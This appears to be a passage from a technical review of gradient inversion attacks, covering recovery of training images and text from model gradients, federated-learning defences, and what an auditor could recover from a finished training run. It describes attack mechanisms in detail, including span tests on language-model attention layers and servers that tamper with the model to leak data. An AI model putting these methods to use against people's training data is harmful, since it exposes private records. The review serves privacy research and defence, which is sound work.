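The CIFAR-10 results are close copies, with a typical pixel error of about 3%, but even 17.2 decibels on ImageNet means an error of about 14%, which is too high for a close copy. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Chen and Liu's baseline looks weak. They report 11.3 decibels for Geiping and colleagues' search on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, while Geiping and colleagues reported about 18 on a network of the same general type. The two networks were not identical, but the search settings may also explain the gap, since such searches are sensitive to them. Geiping and colleagues warn that a failure with default settings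 doesn't show that the data are safe.

On ImageNet, GUIDE improved PSNR but worsened LPIPS. Carletti and colleagues argue that LPIPS is a poor measure of privacy here and prefer DreamSim, a newer distance measure that gives more weight to pose and the shape of objects. GUIDE improved DreamSim from 0.60 to 0.44. Their sample pictures support their argument, since the cleaned versions are easier to recognise. But a better DreamSim score shows that a picture is closer to the original in broad content, and is only weak evidence that the fine detail is right.

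### Recovered detail and invented detail

In the face test, the underlying attack produced a picture of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers), and GUIDE's denoising model enlarged it to 128 by 128 (49,152 numbers). The denoising model had no access to the gradient, so it predicted any detail too fine for the small picture from other people's faces. Such predictions are often good, and all four scores improved. Carletti and colleagues warn that some of the faces may be recognisable. However, an auditor could identify the wrong person, because the model may have filled in the features that distinguish two similar faces.

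The same problem arises wherever software rebuilds an image from incomplete measurements, as in medical scans. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied it with blurred and partly masked photographs in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*. They distinguish visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot, from plausible details that the measurement doesn't support. In one example, a standard diffusion method sharpened a blurred face and added part of a pair of glasses. Jin and colleagues point out that realism, PSNR and LPIPS scores, and a good fit to the measurement don't directly show whether such details are true, so they had people compare the results with the originals.

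Recovered images can contain false detail even when the attack uses no separate generative model, because the trained network under attack has already learned what its classes usually look like. Geiping and colleagues saw this in their recovered photographs. An owl had larger eyes than in the original, a capercaillie had bluer feathers, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice.

The most direct way to test whether a reconstruction's content came from the gradient is to repeat the reconstruction without the gradient. Yin and colleagues did this with DeepInversion, an earlier method that generates pictures from a trained network and a list of labels. Its pictures looked realistic but had little visible connection to the hidden batch. Their LPIPS was still 0.73, slightly better than the 0.75 of Geiping and colleagues' search and far better than the 1.32 of Zhu and colleagues', both of which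 used the gradient. An LPIPS score alone therefore can't show that anything came from the gradient. GradInversion did score better than DeepInversion on both PSNR and LPIPS, even without the exact batch statistics.

Chen and Liu also tested their model on altered gradients. Adding noise to gradients from single images changed the average PSNR only from 20.38 to 20.37 decibels, and setting the smallest 90% of the gradient's entries to zero left the average error at 0.010. They present this as robustness, which is fair for an attacker, since the largest entries may carry most of the useful information. It also means the output does not depend on most of the gradient's finer structure, and Chen and Liu acknowledge that the method recovers fine detail less well than a search does. Feeding in the gradient of an unrelated image would be more informative, because any feature that stayed in the picture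 would have to come from the model.

Part of the benefit of a generative model seems to depend on the hidden images resembling those it was trained on. When Chen and Liu trained on one collection of faces and tested on other images from it, PSNR was 17.9 decibels. It fell to 15.5 when they tested on a collection of Japanese women's faces. GUIDE's improvement in DreamSim shrank from 46% to 32% when the hidden faces came from a different database. However, the new images may also have been harder to recover.

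Repeated runs from different random starts show which features are stable. Yin and colleagues found that separate runs produced the right kinds of objects, but in different places and with different details. Diana and colleagues describe an earlier method for tables that repeats the search 10 to 30 times and treats the quarter of the values that vary least as reliable. But stability is only weak evidence, because every run can share the same bias, such as the owl's large eyes. GradInversion also pulls its parallel runs towards their average to improve the picture, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

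### What can an observer check without the original?

Researchers can score a recovered image with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS because they have the original to compare it with, but an auditor usually doesn't. Diana and colleagues note that even an attack that reliably recovers a tenth of a batch is much less useful in practice if the attacker can't tell which tenth. Visual inspection works reasonably well when failed recoveries look like noise, but not when a generative model makes every result look like a photograph.

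An auditor with the model can still recalculate the gradient from the recovered images and compare it with the observed one. *HalluGen* (2025), which deals with image restoration in general, distinguishes false details that contradict the measurement from those that agree with it. Recalculating the gradient can expose only the first kind. The comparison also tests the batch as a whole, so a mismatch doesn't show which image is wrong.

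A closer match is stronger evidence that the recovered image is correct. A gradient usually has far more entries than the image has pixels, so an almost perfect match on a single image could be strong evidence. Searches on large networks rarely get that close. In GradInversion's test on a batch of 8 images, the distance between the gradients fell only to about 31% of its starting value, and many different pictures could match that closely. GUIDE applies its denoising model after the search and does not search again, so the sharper picture may match the gradient less closely than the blurred one.

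Even a blurred recovery can be enough to identify the original photograph if the auditor has a collection that may contain it. For each recovered picture, Yin and colleagues found the closest image in the dataset by comparing a network's internal values for the two images. At a batch size of 48, the closest image was the true original about 28% of the time. The auditor would still need a way to recognise the wrong matches.

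An auditor could also measure how often a method invents details. The auditor would take known images similar to the suspected ones, calculate their gradients with the same model and batch size, run the same reconstruction, and count how often a particular kind of detail, such as a person's identity or the writing on a sign, comes out right. GUIDE already produces suitable pairs of images to train its denoising model, though the auditor would have to set some aside for this test. The resulting error rate would be valid only if the known images resemble the hidden ones, and it would not prove that any one picture is correct. Some exact methods can provide that proof, as the label test of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi does. An auditor would need independent evidence before relying on the details of a picture recovered by searching.

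## How much text can be recovered from a language model's gradients?

Searching for a matching gradient works on images partly because software can brighten any pixel slightly and check whether the match improves. Text can't be adjusted this gradually. There is no token halfway between "doctor" and "lawyer", because each token comes from a fixed list, which has about 50,000 entries in the older language model GPT-2.

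Language models turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers looked up in a table. An attacker can adjust those numbers gradually and pick the nearest token at the end. But the adjusted vector may end up closest to the wrong token, and the right tokens may come out in the wrong order.

Two early methods tried to recover text from gradients. TAG (2021) kept the search used for images but changed how it measures the distance between gradients, adding the absolute differences to the squared ones. According to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), it recovered up to half of the tokens on average. LAMP (2022) alternates gradual adjustment with swaps and moves of whole tokens, and uses a separate language model to find the order that reads most naturally. In tests by *DAGER* (2024) on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, LAMP scored 90% on ROUGE-1 (shared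 words) and 52% on ROUGE-2 (shared pairs of neighbouring words) for single short sentences. For batches of 8, the scores were 53% and 13%. On GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 score for batches of 8 was 9%.

Even those scores may be too high. In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang and Li found that the published code for such attacks computed the gradients with dropout switched off. Dropout sets some of a model's internal values to zero at random during training. When Wang and Li switched it on, LAMP recovered much less.

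### Testing whether a token was present

*DAGER* tests each token in the vocabulary separately instead of searching for a matching gradient. It uses the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. Each attention layer multiplies every token's vector by a table of query weights, W, and uses the result to decide which other tokens to draw on. If Z is a table with one row per token in the batch, then:

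queries = Z × W

gradient of W = Zᵀ × G

Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped, so each token's vector becomes a column. G has one row per token, and its entries are the rates at which the loss would change with each query value. As in a fully connected layer, each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, which here are the token vectors.

Suppose each token's vector has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One column of the gradient might be 0.2 times the first vector plus 0.3 times the second, which is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Another might use the weights −0.1 and 0.4, which gives (−0.1, 0.4, 0.3). In every weighted sum of the two vectors, the third number equals the first plus the second, so all the columns lie in one plane. This plane is the span of the two vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. To test a candidate token,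 the observer checks whether its vector lies in the plane. The vector (1, 0, 1) passes, while (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

A token that wasn't in the batch could pass by coincidence, as (2, −1, 1) would. But a plane has no volume, so a random vector in three-dimensional space has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Real models use far more than three numbers per token. This count, called the hidden width, is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

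The test works if the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden width and the rows of G are linearly independent. The gradient's columns are weighted sums of the token vectors, so their span lies within the span of the token vectors. Under these two conditions, both spans have the same dimension, so they are identical. In practice, rounding errors push even the correct vectors slightly off the span. The method therefore measures each candidate's distance from the span and accepts the candidate if that distance is below a threshold.

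### Rebuilding the sentences

In GPT-2, the vector entering the first attention layer depends on the token and its position. The test therefore produces a list of possible tokens for each position, but doesn't show which ones belong to the same sentence. The vectors entering the second attention layer do show this, because the first layer has already mixed each token's vector with those of other tokens in its sentence.

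GPT-2 and most chatbot models process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. This lets an attacker rebuild a sentence one token at a time. The attacker takes a possible first token, adds each possible second token, runs the pair through the first layer, and checks whether the second token's vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. Wrong continuations fail this test, and the attacker extends the ones that pass.

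Suppose a batch has 30 sentences of 20 tokens, with 30 candidates for each position. The candidates could form about 3 × 10²⁹ sentences. If each round keeps only the correct beginnings, the attacker tests 30 candidates for each of 30 beginnings at 20 positions, or 18,000 tests in total. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left only the 32 correct ones.

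The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores that *DAGER* reports for larger batches. CoLA contains short example sentences, while SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain text from film reviews.

| Model and data | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 13.7% |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100% | 98.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
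| Llama 2, CoLA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, SST-2 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Llama 2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

The ROUGE-2 scores are nearly as high wherever recovery works, so the words are also in the right order. The models were pre-trained rather than randomly initialized, and the attacker needed neither the labels nor the sentence lengths. In a single experiment, the method also recovered a 512-token legal text perfectly from a GPT-2 gradient, while LAMP's ROUGE-1 in the same setting was 10%. Recovery was slow for the largest batches, taking more than two hours per batch of 128 on Llama 2.

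BERT is harder to attack because the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't confirm the beginning before guessing the rest. *DAGER* instead tries complete sentences, up to 10 million of them. For batches of 8, its ROUGE-1 score was 68% on CoLA and 37% on Rotten Tomatoes.

### Using the span to guide a search

A fixed threshold makes the test fragile, since a small error in the gradient can make it reject a correct token. *TIGER*, published in June 2026, instead starts from a random vector, gradually adjusts it to reduce its distance from the spans of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest token. For left-to-right models, it recovers one token at a time, trying 500 starting points for each.

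For models that read in both directions, the method adjusts the whole batch at once and adds a penalty when the recovered vectors don't cover the entire span. This penalty stops the search from finding the same sentence repeatedly. Without it, the search returned four copies of the same passage in 3 of 10 runs, and average ROUGE-1 fell from 72% to 41%.

The tests used passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On Gemma-3-4B, a left-to-right model from Google, *TIGER* scored 98.8% on ROUGE-1 for a single 16-token passage and 92.2% for a batch of 8, slightly better than *DAGER*. *TIGER* also tolerates some random noise in the gradient, while *DAGER* scored zero at every noise level tested. The paper's main claim is a ROUGE-1 above 70% with noise of up to 0.001 (the standard deviation of the noise added to each entry), but this holds only for a single 16-token passage, where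 the score was 71.1%. For batches of 2, 4 and 8, it was 38.1%, 27.8% and 19.4%.

On EmbeddingGemma-300M, which reads in both directions, the score was 60.3% for 16 passages of 16 tokens without noise. With noise of 0.00001, it fell to 22.3%, close to LAMP's 22.9%. LAMP scored 23.3% without noise, so a score in the low twenties may reflect little more than common words that any guess would include. Word order was also recovered less well in longer passages. For a single passage of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5%, but ROUGE-L, which takes order into account, was 26.5%.

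The two papers differ on how much numerical precision matters. *TIGER* mostly used 32-bit gradients. Switching to the 16-bit format bfloat16 lowered its own ROUGE-1 on Gemma from 99.1% to 94.5% and *DAGER*'s to zero. But *DAGER* reports scores above 99% at 16 bits on two Llama 3 models. The difference may come from the thresholds or from the 16-bit format used, since some formats keep more digits than others.

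### More tokens than dimensions

In the example with three numbers per vector, adding a token with the vector (1, 1, 0) to the batch would make the test useless. The three tokens' vectors would span all of three-dimensional space, so every candidate token would pass, whether or not it was in the batch. In general, the span can't have more dimensions than the number of tokens in the batch or the hidden width, whichever is smaller. If it reaches the hidden width, the test can't rule out any token.

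This explains the pattern in the table. A batch of 64 sentences reaches GPT-2's hidden width of 768 at an average of 12 tokens per sentence. With Llama 2, even a batch of 128 has room for 32 tokens per sentence. *DAGER* concludes that larger models are more exposed because they have a larger hidden width, and describes the token limit as almost always satisfied in practice.

That is plausible for a phone or a hospital that trains on a few short texts, but not for pre-training. None of these papers compares the limit with an ordinary pre-training step, but the arithmetic is simple:

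| Gradient | Tokens | Hidden width | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 passages of 16 tokens | 256 | 768 | 0.33 |
| One step of a GPT-2 training run | 491,520 | 768 | 640 |

Wider models don't solve the problem, because developers also train them on more tokens per step. A training step of Olmo 3's smaller model, which has a hidden width of 4,096, would have 1,024 tokens per dimension. Even if an auditor could obtain the gradient of a single 8,192-token sequence, it would cover twice as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions.

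Repeated tokens loosen the limit slightly. In many recent models, the vectors entering the first layer don't depend on position, so a token that occurs 50 times adds only one dimension. The first-layer test might still list the tokens in a single long document. It would not reveal their order, because by the second layer the same token generally has a different vector each time it occurs. But a full pre-training step would normally contain far more than 768 different tokens.

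But this limit applies only to the span test, which doesn't use all the information in a gradient. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the spans only to narrow down the candidates. It assembles candidate sentences with the help of a language model and calculates the gradient each would produce on its own. It then picks the sentence that best explains the observed gradient, subtracts that sentence's estimated contribution, and repeats with what remains.

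The method was tested with GPT-J-6B on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. A batch of 16 reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the model's hidden width of 4,096. At that batch size, the method's ROUGE-L was 76.4%, compared with 31.6% for *DAGER*. It still recovered some text from batches of 128, which contain at most 65,536 tokens, less than a seventh of the number in the GPT-2 step in the table.

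Batches of long documents also produce errors that are hard to spot. Li and Li show examples in which *DAGER* repeated plausible phrases or mixed up reviews that began similarly. The recovered text can read fluently and still be wrong, just as recovered photographs can contain invented details. Li and Li's own method relies partly on a language model to favor natural-sounding text, and they don't guarantee that its output is correct.

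*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combines the span with the older approach of matching gradients. With GPT-2 and clinical notes, it recovered 77% of the words from batches of 16 and 20% from batches of 128, as measured by ROUGE-1. The ROUGE-L at 128 was only 3%, so almost nothing was in the right order. Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. For *DAGER* on batches of 32 Rotten Tomatoes sentences with GPT-2, *FedSpy-LLM* reports a ROUGE-1 of 75%, while the original *DAGER* paper reports 98%.

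### When developers train only an adapter

Fine-tuning often uses smaller batches, but the auditor may have less of the gradient to examine. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small addition, called an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow tables, A × B, to a weight table W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter's rank is 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. The developer then trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

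The gradient of A is again Zᵀ multiplied by another table, so its columns are weighted sums of the token vectors, but it has only as many columns as the adapter's rank. If the batch has more tokens than that, the columns cover only part of the tokens' span, and the test rejects tokens that were present, which is the opposite of the earlier failure. In the earlier example with two tokens, an adapter of rank 1 might give the observer only the column (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Neither (1, 0, 1) nor (0, 1, 1) is a multiple of it, so the test would reject both.

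*DAGER* scored about 95% on batches of four Rotten Tomatoes sentences with a rank of 256, which it describes as standard for Llama 2. It ran the attack only after three passes through the data, because B starts as all zeros and A's gradient reveals less at first. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) puts the usual rank between 1 and 64. At 64, the entire batch would have to be shorter than a typical paragraph for the attack to work.

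Beyond that limit, some text may still be recoverable. Meerza and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, using batches of four CoLA sentences:

| Model and method | ROUGE-1, ordinary | ROUGE-1, SLoRA | ROUGE-2, SLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, *DAGER* | 100% | 58.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-2, Meerza and colleagues | 94.3% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| Llama 2, *DAGER* | 100% | 48.7% | 31.2% |
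| Llama 2, Meerza and colleagues | 96.6% | 55.7% | 36.3% |

Roughly half of the words are recovered, but only about a third of the pairs of neighbouring words. Meerza and colleagues used small batches because the older methods recovered nothing meaningful from larger ones.

Bottleneck adapters leak much more. These small extra layers compress each token's vector into fewer numbers, apply ReLU and expand the result. They have biases, so an attacker can divide weight gradients by bias gradients, as in a fully connected network, and test whether a token's vector lies in the span of the ratios. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, recovered batches of up to 128 sentences from Qwen2.5-7B with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of 100%. With GPT-2 Large, the attack worked on batches of 32 but scored zero at 64 on two of the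 three datasets.

The near-perfect scores that Chen and colleagues report are weak evidence about LoRA. They prove that their attack can't identify more tokens than the width of the bottleneck, and in their main tests the bottleneck was half the model's hidden width, far wider than the usual LoRA rank. Their abstract refers to "low-rank adapters", but they say in the paper that the attack doesn't directly apply to other kinds of efficient fine-tuning.

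An attacker may also want particular details more than whole sentences. *ReCIT* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) recovers personal data by combining tokens extracted from the gradient with information the model has memorised. An updated version of *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested this attack on three datasets, with LoRA, two other adapter methods and full fine-tuning. In every case, the attack extracted a smaller share of the personal data as the batch size grew from 2 to 16 to 128.

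Image models trained with LoRA also leak training data, although *Breaking the Privacy Promise* found that their gradients contain less information and fewer clues about where each patch belongs in the image. Sami and colleagues get around the rank limit for both text and images by having the server tamper with the model so that adapters in different layers reveal different tokens. An auditor can't use this method on gradients saved from an ordinary training run, because the tampering has to happen before the gradients are computed.

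## Does recovery still work under ordinary training conditions?

In August 2025, two groups presented opposite answers to this question at the same security conference. Du and colleagues concluded that gradient inversion is constrained, fragile and easy to defend against in practical federated learning. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues reported that gradient inversion works under realistic conditions and blamed earlier failures on poor search methods.

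Assessments of whether recovery works affect real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the weights the providers exchanged might expose patient data to gradient inversion, and the pilot did not continue.

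### Several steps, larger images and later training

In federated averaging, the server sees only the total change in the weights after several steps. Suppose a participant trains the one-weight model from the first section twice on the same example, x = 3 and y = 9. The first gradient is −18 and moves the weight from 2 to 2.18. At this new weight the gradient is −14.76, which moves the weight to 2.3276. A server that knows the learning rate and the number of steps can calculate the average gradient, −16.38. But the example's gradient at the starting weight is −18, so a search for an example whose gradient there is −16.38 will find the wrong one.

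Du and colleagues measured this effect with two searches, one that adjusts pixels and one that adjusts the input to a generative model. The participant trained on the same 4 or 8 small images at every step. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the recovered images and the originals (lower means more similar).

| Images and search | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
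| 4 from CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, generative model | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100, pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100, generative model | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable, so by their standard all four searches had failed by the fourth step. They also tested the more usual case in which each step uses different images. After ten steps of four CIFAR-10 images each, the pixel search scored 0.143 when the server had the batch size and other training settings, only slightly better than the 0.145 it scored when the server treated the training as one large step.

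With a single training step, four attacks on a ResNet-18 worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. Reconstructions of larger images lost the details that matter most for privacy, such as the time on a clock or the text on a sign, though they kept the clock's outline and the sign's background.

Recovery also depended on the stage of training. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds and attacked them in every round, but recovery worked only in the early rounds. For the network VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. The one-weight model shows why. Once its weight reaches 3, it fits both x = 3, y = 9 and x = 1, y = 3 exactly. The gradient is zero for every example the model fits exactly, so an attacker can't use it to work out which of them the model was trained on.

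Wang, Hugh and Li had already found in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* that the code for several well-known attacks starts the network with weights from an unusually wide range, which makes the gradients larger and more informative. When they attacked a pre-trained network instead, the recovered images were hardly recognisable.

Small differences in a network's design also change the result. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Removing a single skip connection from a ResNet made recovery much worse, especially if it was near the input. In GoogLeNet, Du and colleagues got a better result from the gradient of one block, with 2.27% of the weights, than from the whole gradient (an LPIPS of 0.088 against 0.205). The whole gradient includes that block, so it contains at least as much information, but the search made worse use of it. This fits Fan and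 colleagues' explanation for earlier failures.

### A better search

Fan and colleagues argue that the true image is usually the only good match for a gradient, because a gradient has far more entries than the images have pixels. One of their networks has 4.9 million weights, while a batch of 128 handwritten digits has 100,352 pixel values. In their tests, older search methods stopped far from a close match, even after several restarts.

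Their attack, FedLeak, makes two main changes to the search. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which respond most to changes in the image. It also checks the slope slightly ahead before each move and shortens the move if the two slopes disagree. Suppose a search for the lowest point of x² starts at 0.5 and subtracts the full slope at each step. The slope there is 1, so the search moves to −0.5, where the slope is −1, and it keeps jumping between these two points. Mixing 70% of the first slope with 30% of the second gives 0.4, so the search moves to 0.1 instead.

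To choose realistic conditions, Fan and colleagues reviewed medical studies and the default settings of federated learning software. They settled on batches of 16 to 64, pre-trained networks and up to 12 local steps, and attacked at intervals up to round 10,000. On small CIFAR-10 images in batches of 16, FedLeak reached 23.1 decibels, compared with 11.3 for the best older search. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, also in batches of 16, the average PSNR fell as the number of steps rose:

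| Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack with a generative model | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| FedLeak | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 13.6 |

A PSNR of 18.4 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 12% of the full range, and 13.6 to about 21%. FedLeak does better than the older attack at every point, but extra steps also make its reconstructions worse. Later in training, it does better than Du and colleagues would predict. With batches of 32, it reached 19.6 decibels on an untrained network and 17.7 on a pre-trained one, and its performance changed little after the first several rounds.

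The two groups also disagree about what counts as a successful recovery. In the 12-step test, FedLeak's average LPIPS was 0.34, far above the limit of 0.1 that Du and colleagues set. But three volunteers judged that 20.4% of its pictures strongly resembled the originals in content, compared with 0.35% for the older attack. The limit of 0.1 seems too strict for larger pictures, since the recognisable photographs that Yin and colleagues recovered scored 0.48. But the volunteers' test may be too lenient, because the tissue images come from only five classes, and two slides of the same kind of tissue can look alike even when they come from different patients.

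The argument about the number of pixels also fails in some of FedLeak's own tests. A batch of 64 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels has 9.6 million pixel values, about twice the number of weights in the network. Du and colleagues argue that in such cases at least one other set of images produces the same gradient. A search can then find the right images only with an added constraint, such as FedLeak's bias toward smooth images.

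### Do newer networks and attacks settle the dispute?

Valadi and colleagues tested a passive server under conditions that strongly favoured the attack, with one image, one training step and a known label. The attack still largely failed on five image networks in their standard versions for full-sized ImageNet photographs. It recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, a transformer, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost to noise.

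They trace much of the difference to normalization. During training, batch normalization uses statistics from the current images, which makes the gradient depend on the hidden image in a more complicated way. In inference mode, which is normally used for making predictions, it uses stored averages instead. One version of ResNet-18 resisted the attack in training mode but not in inference mode. Wang, Hugh and Li found that well-known attacks on ResNets relied on code that switched the participant's network to inference mode, which casts doubt on some earlier results.

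The stored averages can also leak the current batch's statistics. After each step, the usual rule sets the new average to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's value. If the average rises from 2 to 2.3, the batch's value must have been 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2 = 5. A server that receives the updated averages can therefore work out the exact batch statistics that made GradInversion more accurate, but only if the participant shares the averages and takes a single step.

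To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each point, they checked whether the next step improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps of the same length. For three object detectors in training mode, at least one random step did better in 88 to 97% of cases. This shows that this kind of search has little to guide it. Valadi and colleagues take it as evidence that the gradients don't expose enough information, but the true image would still match the gradient perfectly, so a different method might find it.

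Their study doesn't refute FedLeak, because it used a different search and excluded generative models. It also tested only one image per setting. Valadi and colleagues warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

Attacks published in 2026 address only part of the criticism. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's subtraction method shows that batching 128 photographs together does not always prevent their recovery, but it requires the exact gradient of a single step and a fully connected first layer. *TIGER*, which recovers text, tolerates a little noise in the gradient, but it also uses the gradient of a single step.

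### What do defences remove from the gradient?

Ordinary training makes recovery harder, even without a deliberate defence. Averaging over a batch hides the individual gradients, and taking several steps mixes gradients calculated at different weights. Du and colleagues note that the language model GPT-3 was trained on batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, which they consider too large for any current attack.

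Compression reduces the amount of data participants have to send. One form, quantization, rounds every gradient entry to one of a few values. Two bits per entry allow only four values, so most of the fine differences between entries disappear. Du and colleagues found that two-bit quantization stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Fan and colleagues found that quantization stopped FedLeak only when accuracy fell to about 10%. They tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits, but not the two-bit setting that Du and colleagues recommend, so the disagreement is unresolved.

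Sparsification, another form of compression, sends only the largest gradient entries. It is probably a weak defence, because those entries contain most of the information an attacker needs. FedLeak worked almost as well with the largest 20% of entries as with all of them, but recovered very little from the smallest 20%.

Differential privacy limits the influence of any single example. In its usual form, the participant shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and then adds random noise. The guarantee is that adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A lower ε means more noise and stronger protection.

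Fan and colleagues combined such noise with Soteria, a defence that blanks out part of the last layer's gradient. FedLeak still recovered some content at an ε of 1,000 but nothing useful at 100. An ε of 100 is almost worthless as a formal guarantee, because it allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, but the noise still stopped this attack. Noise can also severely reduce the model's accuracy. Fan and colleagues cite a ResNet-18 that reached only about 10% accuracy on ImageNet with an ε of 71.

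Ren and Zhang (2026, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*) try to reduce this drawback by adding noise only at right angles to the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the noise is (−8, 6), which are at right angles because 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0. The participant sends their sum, (−5, 10), which looks quite different from the true gradient. A small enough step using this sum still reduces the loss by about as much as one using the true gradient, because the added noise barely changes the loss. Ren and Zhang report a better balance between privacy and accuracy than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays.

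Secure aggregation shows the server the total of the participants' gradients but hides each one. Suppose two participants have gradients of −18 and 2 and secretly agree on the number 50. The first adds it and sends 32, while the second subtracts it and sends −48. The server adds the messages to get −16 and halves that to get the correct average, −8, but cannot work out either gradient. With 12 local steps and batches of 16, FedLeak became much weaker when the server saw only the total from two participants, and it failed with three. But secure aggregation added about 702 seconds of computation per participant in each round, while the training itself took 2.6 seconds.

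### Servers that alter the model

A server can get around some of these obstacles by changing the model before sending it out. Some attacks insert extra layers that copy the input into the gradient. Others set most of the last layer's weights to zero so that one example dominates the average, and still others train the model together with a secret decoder. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust the first layer's biases so that each neuron fires on a suitable number of examples, which lets the server recover up to 98% of a batch of 300.

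Participants can look for signs of such changes. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined four recent attacks, including some that their inventors described as hard to notice. They detected all four by checking for statistically improbable patterns in the weights and unusual loss and gradient behaviour. To run these checks, a participant needs to keep only one extra copy of the model, from the last round it took part in. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks are so limited in practice that special detection may be unnecessary.

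### Which assumptions could an auditor meet?

Du and colleagues sort the assumptions behind published attacks into six levels by how easily a federated server could meet them. The last column of the table applies the same levels to an auditor who examines a large model after training. None of these experiments involved an auditor, so that column is inferred from how developers normally train such models.

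| Level | What the attack needs | Federated server, according to Du and colleagues | Auditor of a finished run (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the data's dimensions and the number of examples | Readily available | Could demand most of this, but the gradients are usually gone |
| 1 | General patterns, such as the smoothness of photographs | Readily available | Readily available |
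| 2 | Data similar to the hidden data | Sometimes possible to guess | Could demand the declared data, which may differ from the hidden data |
| 3 | Training settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and optimizer | Usually unavailable | Could demand them |
| 4 | Batch normalization statistics | Not normally sent | At most running averages, if the network uses them |
| 5 | A changed model or training procedure | Possible but easy to detect | Impossible once training is over |

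The researchers disagree about Level 3 even for a federated server. Fan and colleagues assume the server knows the learning rate and batch size, and consider this part of the ordinary procedure.

An auditor with legal powers could demand these settings, along with the number of steps, the order of the data and the random seeds. With the right seed, the auditor might be able to recalculate the noise added for differential privacy and subtract it. But knowing the settings probably wouldn't be enough to recover unknown examples, since it hardly improved the searches that Du and colleagues tested. The order of the data wouldn't directly reveal a hidden example either, because a dishonest developer would leave that example off the list. This information is more useful for recalculating an update from data the auditor already has.

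Gradients are easy for a federated server to get but hard for an auditor, who without them has to work from the difference between two checkpoints. FedLeak lost much of its accuracy after only 12 steps on 192 images, while neighbouring public checkpoints of Olmo 3 are 1,000 steps and 512,000 sequences apart. The Olmo 3 checkpoints also come from late in training, when gradients tend to reveal less.

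A regulator could require developers to save some gradients, but it would have to do so before training starts. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, saving one gradient every 10,000 steps would produce about 140 files totaling 2 terabytes. Storing them is affordable, but each gradient would average over about 4 million tokens, far too many for the text recovery methods tested so far.

Altering the model afterwards wouldn't help an auditor, because only the developer has the hidden examples that would have to be run through it. A developer who wanted to conceal an example could run different data. An auditor would probably have the best chance of recovering unknown examples from a short fine-tuning run with small batches, provided the developer had kept the gradient of each step.

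## What do checkpoints and finished weights reveal about the training data?

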